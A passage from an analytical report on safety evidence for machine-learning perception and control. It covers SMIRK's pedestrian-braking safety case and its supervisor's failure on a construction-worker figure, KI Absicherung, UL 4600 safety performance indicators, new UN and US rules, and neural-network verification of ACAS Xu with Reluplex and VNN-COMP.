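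Retraining is another difficulty. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) examines how a supervisor's performance changes as the network it monitors is trained for longer, and warns that tuning can be volatile because training shifts the network's parameters. A developer who improves the network may have to produce the evidence for its supervisor again. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes a proposal to monitor several layers at once, since different inputs disturb different layers.

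*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) turns the supervisor's job into something like a safety requirement. The network assigns a class to every pixel, such as road or person, and the supervisor rejects pixels that lie too far from the training data. Two quantities then matter:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted pixels}}{\text{all pixels}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{misclassified accepted pixels}}{\text{accepted pixels}}.$$

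A stricter supervisor should lower the risk, but it also lowers the coverage. The study assumes that risk must be at most 15% and coverage at least 50%. A new data set counts as familiar if some rejection threshold meets both limits on it. The new data sets differ in sensor position, location or labelling, so a developer could use the same test to address Volvo's question about trucks.

The assumed limits are loose. In an image of a million pixels, the supervisor could reject 500,000, the network could get 75,000 of the rest wrong, and the system would still comply, even if the pedestrian were in the rejected half. The study presents the limits as examples for the network alone, with stricter ones expected for a full perception system, but nobody in this line of work had derived such limits from an acceptable accident rate.

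### SMIRK's eight pedestrians

SMIRK is a complete braking system that includes the supervisor. The team deliberately kept its operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

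A decision to brake goes through these steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If it is under four seconds, the software looks at the camera image.
2. YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf network design with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian.
3. The supervisor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data.
4. A short set of handwritten rules catches absurdities, such as a pedestrian who flies.
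5. If everything agrees, the car brakes at full power.

The supervisor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. With \(x_i\) for the original pixel values and \(x'_i\) for the rebuilt ones, SMIRK rejects the object if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2 > 0.004.$$

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to be detected. They got better results by cropping the image to the detected object and stretching the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The supervisor still couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

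All the training and test images come from the simulator, which has eight human figures. The team ran each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928, and added 100 with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. It trained the detector on three of the figures (two men and a woman) and used two more for internal tests. It reserved the last three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for verification by engineers from another company, Infotiv, who had not helped develop the model.

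Keeping whole figures apart is good practice because it rules out near-copies, but it also shows that the size of the test is weak evidence. The verification set has 202,712 images with a pedestrian. If the images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality, the formula used for the runway finder's margin, would give a margin of 0.4 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. For estimating how well the network detects people it has never seen, the sample size is closer to three, which gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points.

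The simulator also makes the hardest claims about data easy to support. Borg and colleagues used the simulator's catalogue of objects, rather than traffic observations or accident statistics, to decide who might appear on the road. The data cover every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain because the catalogue defines the types. The labels are accurate because the simulator records where it draws each person. AMLAS requires evidence that the test platform represents the operational one, which the golf cart team could not show. This is easy to show for SMIRK because it operates in the same simulator where Borg and colleagues tested it.

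### One claim from requirement to evidence

Since a single missed frame matters less than a run of them, the requirement on sequences is a good one to follow through the safety case:

1. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The recognition component must therefore identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision under four seconds.
3. In 99% of sequences of five frames, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
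4. Infotiv's engineers ran the detector and supervisor on the verification images and counted the sequences with two or more misses.
5. They found 3,499 among 152,090 sequences, or 2.3%.
6. The team recorded the requirement as satisfied.

The requirement as written allows 1%. The results table uses a limit of 3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The main results on the verification data look like this:

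| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly identified, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

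On a strict reading, neither version meets all four requirements. The detector alone makes too many false detections, and with the supervisor it misses pedestrians in too many sequences. This may be a drafting error rather than a lowered standard, since the complete component scored 0.24% on the internal test data and would have passed either way. An assessor would still have to send the safety case back.

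The same figures settle whether misses fall independently. With the supervisor on, the component missed a share \(p \approx 2.0\%\) of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, the share of sequences with at least two would be

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4 \approx 0.4\%.$$

The observed share is about six times that, and for the detector alone it is about 70 times what independence would predict. So any safety argument that multiplies single-frame error rates together will be much too optimistic, even in a simulator with perfect weather.

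The limits are weakly justified. The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS, and the team adapted most of the other requirements from a 2020 paper on pedestrian crossings that shares four authors with AMLAS. Borg and colleagues report that they checked the 93% in a feasibility study and in system tests, but they don't derive it from an acceptable number of injuries, which was the point of the workshop question about targets.

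### The construction worker

The supervisor did what the team built it to do. It rejected every simple shape and cut the false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. (Those that remained came from images of real pedestrians. If the detector's box overlaps a real person too poorly, the scoring counts it as a false detection, although braking would be right.)

It also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. One of the paper's tables gives 2,972, but the other counts only add up with the lower figure. Misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of children rose by 203 and misses of women by 13. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker, so he accounts for 92% of the increase.

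The paper discusses the children but doesn't mention him. A likely explanation is that his clothes look unlike anything on the three figures in the training data. If so, the supervisor correctly flagged him as unfamiliar, but SMIRK handled that result incorrectly. An unfamiliar object could be a traffic cone or a person in unusual clothes, and the developer can't tell which from the autoencoder's error.

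In the workshops, the plan was to hand over to a safe track after a rejection. SMIRK instead doesn't brake and leaves the car to the human driver, and once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames. Borg and colleagues reason that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK missed, but can do almost nothing about a car that brakes hard for no reason. This is reasonable for a system that assists an attentive driver, but a driverless car would need a different response, and probably a different safety case.

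Tests of the whole system didn't expose the problem. From 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance, the team chose 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and braking had only slowed the car from 16 to 15.99 metres a second when it hit them. SMIRK still met its top requirement, which is that it brakes, not that it prevents the collision. The team also ran 13 scenarios with simple shapes, in which SMIRK never braked, and repeated all the scenarios with small random changes.

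The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs counting repeats. If each run had a 4% chance of failure, roughly the rate at which the detector misses him in single images, there would be about a 72% chance of all eight passing.

### Whether a simulated case is only paperwork

SMIRK arguably shows only that a team can complete the paperwork, since all 34 documents are in place but one of the claims does not hold as written. The team chose the operating environment, adopted existing performance limits, produced the evidence and decided that it was sufficient. The team evaluated the case through workshops and journal peer review, but no regulator or independent assessor had to accept it.

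The objection is right about road safety, and the team concedes much of it. Almost nothing varies in the scenes except the moving clouds. Only scripted objects appear on the road, so the network has very few examples of things that aren't pedestrians. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the team says that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. The team did not systematically analyse which parts of the safety case would carry over to a real car, though it expects the data and deployment stages to change the most.

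The objection is weaker when applied to research. Writing the safety case forced the team to build a supervisor and find out that it failed on whole images and at close range, which no template would have revealed. It also gave a realistic measure of the effort, since one empty road needed 185 GB of data and a very long argument. The counts are public, so anyone can find the construction worker in them. If a manufacturer's confidential safety case had the same weakness, only the manufacturer and its assessor could notice it.

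SMIRK is fairly good evidence that people outside York can apply AMLAS, although the AMLAS developers gave the team a workshop. The project's openness was limited in one way that would matter in a real approval, which somebody has to sign. The industrial partners were so reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

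### Germany's larger project

KI Absicherung ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* gives the project's budget as €41 million, about 28 times what EASA paid for MLEAP, with €19.2 million of it from the German economics ministry. Volkswagen led 24 partners, including Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, several technology firms and eight research institutes. The partners presumably covered the rest of the budget, which suggests that the companies saw the problem as a practical one.

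The project aimed to build a stringent, verifiable chain of arguments for AI functions in highly automated vehicles, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a talk from the supplier Continental, outlines the chain. Engineers set requirements, generate data and train the network. They test it with chosen metrics, apply methods to improve it, and use the results as evidence in an assurance case for a specific operational design domain.

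In a hypothetical example, the concern is that the system misses pedestrians half hidden by parked cars. The metric might be the miss rate for each degree of concealment, and the method might be training on more images of partly hidden people. If the miss rate then falls from 12% to 5%, the developer has evidence that the method helped. The chain shows where to address whether 5% is good enough, but it doesn't answer that question.

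Schwalbe describes the project's use case as detection in single frames. That makes the work manageable, but SMIRK's results suggest that it leaves out an important kind of failure, since a network with a low miss rate per frame can still miss the same person several frames in a row.

### Safety concerns and what became of them

Engineers need a list of what can go wrong before they can decide which metrics and methods a safety argument needs. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, four Bosch engineers (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) listed technical concerns about perception networks, discussed ways to mitigate each, and noted which mitigation methods were still missing. The result is very close to a list of evidence gaps. The paper appeared in January 2020, about six months into KI Absicherung, in which Bosch was a partner. It may have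 shaped the project or grown out of it, but the date and the Bosch connection aren't enough to tell which.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) refines earlier lists into fourteen concerns in four categories: the open world in which the car drives, data preparation, the characteristics of the network, and its analysis and evaluation. The list is partly meant to get researchers who propose a mitigation to state which concern it addresses and to what extent, so that a safety engineer can see what remains.

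SMIRK's results were uneven across these categories. The simulator resolved most of the concerns about data. The evidence on the network's characteristics is mixed. The component located pedestrians to within 13 centimetres, well inside its limit of 50, but with the supervisor on it found only 78% of those partly outside the camera's view. Evaluation was thorough for a system of this size, apart from the wrong limit for sequences. SMIRK has almost nothing to offer on the open world, because it was designed for a closed one.

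It is much harder to say which concerns ended with accepted evidence in KI Absicherung. Fraunhofer IAIS reports that the project developed test methods to generate usable evidence, and describes the core result as an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument. Its summary contains no miss rates, limits or list of concerns that the partners considered closed. The consensus is useful, but competing car makers could agree on the form of the argument and still disagree about whether a particular network had passed. According to Borg and colleagues, Willers and colleagues left open in 2020 how anyone can conclude that a safety case covers a concern sufficiently. In the 2023 list of concerns, mitigations are still mainly future work.

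### The road to ISO/PAS 8800

KI Absicherung planned to contribute to official guidance. Its fifth subproject dealt with standards bodies and certification authorities, according to Fraunhofer IKS. In June 2022 Fraunhofer IAIS said that the results would go to ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS announced that Simon Burton, its research director for safety, would speak at the final event on 23 June about the outlook for standards "from the ISO perspective". Burton had also co-written the 2021 study that found claims missing from a pedestrian detection argument.

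So the project had people in positions to influence standards, which is how York's research reached AMLAS and probably how some of MLEAP reached EASA's rules. But these documents record what the project intended in 2022. They don't show which of its methods, if any, the committee wrote into ISO/PAS 8800, and the project would reach the third step towards usable evidence only if the committee included some of them. SMIRK had looser ties to standards. RISE takes part in the work on ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and the team followed that standard alongside AMLAS.

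SMIRK cannot reach the fourth step, reliance in a real decision, because its developers bar it from real vehicles. The German car makers could have used parts of KI Absicherung in their own development without telling anyone, so the lack of reports about production cars is little evidence that they didn't. The supervisors still needed work at the start of 2024, when researchers were testing them against limits the researchers themselves had assumed, more than six years after the workshops had asked where such limits should come from. York's own worked safety case for a car's object detector followed in 2025, which suggests that engineers still wanted complete examples to learn from.

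## UL 4600 and the evidence it asks of self-driving vehicles

UL 4600 covers a whole self-driving vehicle, along with its software updates, maintenance and the safety culture of the company behind it, whereas AMLAS and the Swedish and German safety cases each deal with one learned component. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that writes safety standards, developed it with Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Edge Case Research. According to UL, a panel of stakeholders from several countries proposed content, voted on it and agreed on a text.

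UL 4600 is a voluntary standard. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), came out in April 2020 and used light road vehicles as its main example. A second edition followed in March 2022, and a third added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The third edition is 291 pages long, and sellers' catalogues still listed it as current in June 2026.

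### Prompts without pass marks

UL 4600 requires a safety case and sets out what it should cover. The standard's core chapters consist of numbered clauses, each with "prompt elements" that list things the developer should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the five classes of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall.

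UL 4600 doesn't set a required level of safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out. Its definitions are also a little circular. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a vehicle counts as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case. The developer writes the safety case, and so also decides what "safe" means. An assessor can object that the developer has argued poorly for the chosen level, but the standard contains no number to compare it with.

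One highly recommended prompt is for the developer to add up the risks, which makes a lax target harder to hide. Suppose a developer lists 500 hazards and shows that each would cause a fatal crash no more than once in a billion hours of driving. Each risk looks negligible, but together they allow one fatal crash every 2 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would reach 2 million hours in 200 days.

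### How a prompt exposes a missing argument

The standard treats machine learning the same way. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) looked at the draft that went to a vote before publication. That draft required developers to support the claim that perception works acceptably well by reporting at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses a real object) and the false positive rate (how often it detects one that isn't there), but it did not prescribe how to test for either.

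Even this can expose a bad argument. Suppose a developer's network classifies 98.8% of 10,000 test images correctly. Only 500 of the images show a pedestrian, and the network misses 100 of them, a false negative rate of 20%. It also reports a pedestrian in 20 of the 9,500 images without one, a false positive rate of 0.2%. The accuracy figure is correct, but the developer now has to explain why a car that misses one pedestrian in five is safe, and probably can't.

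The two rates can still conceal a good deal. SMIRK met its limit for missed pedestrians within 50 metres, even though the construction worker accounted for most of the misses that its supervisor added. To find him, somebody has to break the rate down by type of pedestrian. UL 4600's long lists of unusual operating conditions are meant to encourage that sort of thinking, but the developer still has to find or invent the method that produces the evidence. (The second edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), so details of the draft may have changed.)

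### A claim that the fleet can prove false

The standard's most distinctive demand is that developers keep checking the safety case after the vehicles are on the road, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI compares a measurement with a threshold and ties the result to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer must treat the claim as false. A claim can also be false without any indicator crossing its threshold, so the absence of crossings is weaker evidence than a crossing.

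An example with invented figures shows how this might work for missed detections:

1. The claim is that the car detects pedestrians in plain view at least three seconds before it would reach them, in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters.
2. The measurement is the number of late detections. A car can't count people it never detects, but it can record that somebody first appeared in its log one second away, with nothing in the earlier frames to hide them.
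3. The fleet encounters 200,000 pedestrians a week, so the claim allows an average of 20 late detections. The threshold is breached if a week brings more than 20.
4. After a breach, engineers look for the cause, and the company decides how to respond.

If late detections occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a breach depends on the true rate:

| True rate of late detections | Expected number a week | Chance of a breach in a given week |
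|---|---|---|
| Half the claimed limit | 10 | 0.16% |
| Exactly the claimed limit | 20 | 44% |
| Twice the claimed limit | 40 | 99.96% |

This indicator would detect a doubling almost immediately, but a system that only just satisfies the claim would breach the threshold by chance in nearly half of all weeks. The developer needs either a system well inside the limit or a higher threshold, which would take longer to reveal a real problem. SMIRK's misses clustered, and clustering would make the weekly counts vary more than the table suggests.

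The indicator is also weaker for small fleets. A trial fleet that encounters 2,000 pedestrians a week would need almost two years to collect as much data as the large fleet collects in a week. The indicator is therefore weakest when the vehicle is new and the developer has the least evidence of other kinds.

Late detections are a leading indicator because they can warn of trouble before anyone is hurt, while collisions are a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends that developers compare predictions based on leading indicators with what later happened.

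Ratiu and colleagues describe three kinds of response to a breach. The company can change the safety case and its indicators, restrict how the vehicles operate, or change the vehicles, including their training data. If the late detections in the example cluster on wet roads after dark, the company might keep its cars off those roads, collect more images and retrain the network. In an extreme case it would ground the fleet. This process resembles DARPA's conditional evidence but is slower. A runtime monitor has to stop the car within seconds, whereas an SPI builds up a count over weeks and people decide how to respond.

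### Indicators for the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues wrote out the argument that SPIs keep a safety case valid, then raised eleven objections to it. For example, a leading indicator may not give engineers enough time to respond, and a safety case may be too large to cover. They proposed eight "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures in practice. One is triggered when an indicator is breached again before engineers have finished analysing the previous breach, which would mean that the safety team can't keep up.

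Another indicator triggers when a loss occurs at the vehicle level and no lower-level indicator gave a warning. This is useful for learning from surprises, but it is itself a lagging indicator, so somebody may already have been hurt by the time it triggers. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and leave validation for later.

### A thin link to research

Their paper is also the clearest case of research that cites a UL 4600 requirement as its motivation. The standard mandated SPIs, but the reasoning behind them often stayed implicit, and the paper tries to supply it. That satisfies the tests on dates and citations. Germany's research ministry partly funded the work through the MANNHEIM-AutoDevSafeOps project, but that doesn't show that it did so because of UL 4600. The paper provides an argument structure for using a count of missed pedestrians, but no new way to obtain that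 count. It also came out after the standard's third edition, so it could not have influenced the current text.

A single search of preprints for work on SPIs found no second paper of this kind, and no project on surprises in operation or on assessing safety cases that existed because of the standard. The search could easily have missed work in journals or in companies. But Ratiu and colleagues reviewed the related literature and knew of no published argument pattern for SPIs four and a half years after the first edition. The method entered guidance before researchers had published the argument for it, which reversed the usual order of steps towards usable evidence.

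The idea of a dynamic safety case was older, but Ratiu and colleagues say the early work on it did not explain how to define the monitors or respond to a violation. UL 4600 addressed that part of the problem. Koopman also co-wrote a 2022 paper on feeding experience from the road into safety cases, so, as at York, some of the follow-up came from people close to the guidance. TIGARS, the golf cart project, can't count as a response because UL 4600 was still a draft under ballot when Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2020. They mentioned it as one of several efforts under way.

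### What companies took from it

UL 4600 is written for companies, so one would expect it to have more influence there. Two of the organisations behind the paper on SPIs, CARIAD and Volkswagen ADMT, belong to the Volkswagen group. The paper describes a safety case framework, published by Wagner and Carlan in 2024, that builds on UL 4600's guidelines and makes SPIs central.

The evidence from the best-known developers is harder to interpret. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021, and Waymo set out its approach to a safety case in 2023. Both came after the first edition of UL 4600, but safety cases were already decades old in other industries, so the dates alone are weak evidence that the standard influenced either company. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (October 2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard", notes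 that it is explicitly non-prescriptive, and lists it with other organisations' proposals. Uber's self-driving division had drawn up its own safety framework before UL 4600 was published. Bloomfield and colleagues trace that framework to a review that reflected the company's experience of an accident.

Companies found safety cases useful, and UL 4600 described in detail what to include in them. It is unclear how much the companies would have done without the standard.

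### Whether prompts can set priorities

Koopman, quoted by UL, described UL 4600 as a collection of requirements and past lessons about safety that developers can draw on when deciding what to put in a safety case. He said this approach is flexible and doesn't overly constrain a technology that changes quickly. By this description, the standard exists to help developers notice what their safety cases lack, and judging it as a research agenda would be a little unfair.

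UL 4600 would make a poor research agenda. It classes its prompts by how strongly the developer ought to respond, not by how far existing methods fall short. A question that an engineer could answer in an afternoon may have the same class as one that nobody knows how to answer. EASA named three missing guarantees and paid for work on each, whereas UL 4600 has hundreds of pages and no research budget. A hurried company could also write a paragraph for every prompt and treat the work as finished.

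One reasonable reply is that the developer has a budget even if the standard doesn't, and a mandatory prompt it can't answer is a good reason to fund research. Another is that SPIs provide a rough ranking, since the claims that fail most often on the road are the ones whose evidence was weakest. But research that a company pays for may stay inside the company, and SPIs can only rank claims that somebody thought to monitor. These replies support UL 4600 more as a tool for one developer than as a way to direct a research field.

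### Safety cases in law

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice on the same requirements because it works under two agreements with different member countries, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

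*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. The performance requirements are stated in words, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and Sidley found no quantitative ones. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. The session report appears with *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

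WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports one general benchmark, that automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human's. Crash rates from deployed fleets may eventually help with that comparison, but an authority must decide whether to approve a new vehicle before it has a crash record.

The rules therefore leave much of what counts as good enough evidence to a separate guidance document. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was still a draft when the forum voted, with a restructured version due in September. Even some definitions were unsettled. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision until July. This is again the problem of an incomplete specification, because a car's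 perception network can't be tested against a category that hasn't been defined.

The UN rules resemble UL 4600 closely enough to suggest some influence, but the record doesn't establish it. Sidley says the rules took roughly ten years, which would mean work on them began before UL 4600. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments by the US road safety regulator, refers to five years of work on the drafts, which would mean work began after UL 4600. Neither source mentions UL 4600.

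A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although WAM reported a wait of about a month. Once they do, safety cases will be part of approval decisions in countries that approve vehicles before sale. China is writing mandatory national standards with more specific technical requirements than these rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

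The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the UN vote does not change its law. Representative Bob Latta's bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would forbid the sale of an automated vehicle unless the manufacturer has developed a safety case. The case would have to explain how the vehicle detects and responds to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and state the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used. The government would receive it on request. The bill cites an SAE document for the levels of automation, but its safety case requirements don't mention UL 4600. Much like UL 4600, the bill leaves the company to choose a limit on missed detections and defend it.

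FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) reports that OOIDA, an association of small trucking businesses, opposed the bill in March because it would let driverless trucks operate without independent safety verification. The objection matters more for a safety case than for a brake test, which anyone can repeat, because a safety case is an argument that someone has to review critically.

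A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless trucks. The manufacturer's safety case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Despite that headline, only a House committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* reports that the full House never voted on the bill and that Congress will probably return to the subject in 2027.

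## ACAS Xu and the verification of neural networks

The engineers behind ACAS Xu found their evidence gap while trying to save memory, without relying on a standard or a regulator's list. All large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X is the next-generation system, and ACAS Xu, its version for unmanned aircraft, advises them to turn left or right.

ACAS Xu's designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty. They computed the best advice for each situation, weighing the risk of a collision against needless alerts, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern on certified avionics hardware.

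### From one table to 45 networks

*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers compressed the table. (Sydney Katz, who led the 2021 proof about taxiing, is a different researcher.) The table had seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers first trained one network to imitate the whole table. To get answers faster, they then replaced that network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the last two inputs.

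Each small network takes the other five inputs and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees a second. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks would take up about 2.3 MB, which is consistent with the reported total of less than 3 MB.

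A table has a finite number of entries, so in principle someone can check them all. A network also gives an answer for every situation between those entries, and nobody could show that all of those answers were sensible. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Spread evenly over five inputs, that many points would cover only about 17 values of each. An encounter passes through many situations, so the real coverage was better, but Katz and colleagues still considered it insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour.

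### How Reluplex checks a property

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, which standard linear programming software handles well. But each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have \(2^{300}\), or about \(2 \times 10^{90}\), combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so probably no method will be fast in every case.

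Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the developer has a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. The paper's own example is a network with one input \(x\) and two neurons:

$$p = x, \qquad q = -x, \qquad y = \max(0,p) + \max(0,q).$$

(Katz and colleagues write that the output always equals the input, but their equations give its absolute value. The two are the same for the inputs in their example.)

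Suppose the property to verify is that \(y\) stays below 0.5 whenever \(x\) is between 0 and 1. Reluplex searches for a counterexample in which \(y\) is between 0.5 and 1. It treats the output of each ReLU as a separate variable, \(p^+\) or \(q^+\), and temporarily allows that variable to differ from the value the ReLU would give for its input.

1. Reluplex sets every variable to 0. The equations hold, but \(y\) is too small.
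2. It raises \(y\) to 0.5. Since \(y = p^+ + q^+\), it also raises \(p^+\) to 0.5.
3. Now \(p^+\) is 0.5 while \(p\) is 0, which no ReLU would produce, so it raises \(p\) to 0.5.
4. Since \(p = x\), it raises \(x\) to 0.5.
5. Since \(q = -x\), it lowers \(q\) to −0.5. The second ReLU turns that into 0, which is the value \(q^+\) already has.

Everything is now consistent, and \(x = 0.5\) is a counterexample. Reluplex never had to consider separately whether a neuron was on or off.

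A slightly different property shows how a proof works. Let \(x\) range from −1 to 1, and suppose the developer claims that \(y\) stays below 1.1. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so simple bounds show only that \(y\) is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. Reluplex can then split on the first neuron. If it is on, \(x\) is at least 0, the second neuron contributes nothing, and \(y = x \le 1\). If it is off, \(x\) is at most 0 and \(y = -x \le 1\). In both cases \(y\) stays below 1.1, so the claim is true.

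One split determined the state of both neurons. The same thing happens in large networks, which is why Reluplex is practical. On the ACAS Xu networks, the researchers often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined the states of all the others.

### The results in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times below are totals over the networks that gave an answer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
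|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
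| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 6 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | none |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

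The runs took about ten days of computing in total, excluding those that timed out. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Thirty-five of 36 networks violated Property 2, but the researchers concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. The specification therefore needed correcting, even though the system has only a few inputs, all familiar physical quantities.

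Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its safeguards against rounding errors increased confidence in the proofs but did not guarantee that they were correct. The proven properties also concern only single advisories. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

### The same benchmark nine years later

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. Organisers run each team's tool on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

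*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 competition. The ACAS Xu benchmark still has the same ten properties, now as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the 13 tools solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Property 6 took 50 hours in 2017, so these tools are at least 1,500 times faster on it. They ran on machines with graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the speedup. A deliberately simple baseline tool solved 49.5% of the problems.

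Vibecheck was one of the three winners on ACAS Xu and came second in the competition overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code.

The networks in the competition have grown too, though the larger ones come with different kinds of property. In this selection from 2026, a problem counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample:

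| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 348 seconds | 62 of 62 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |

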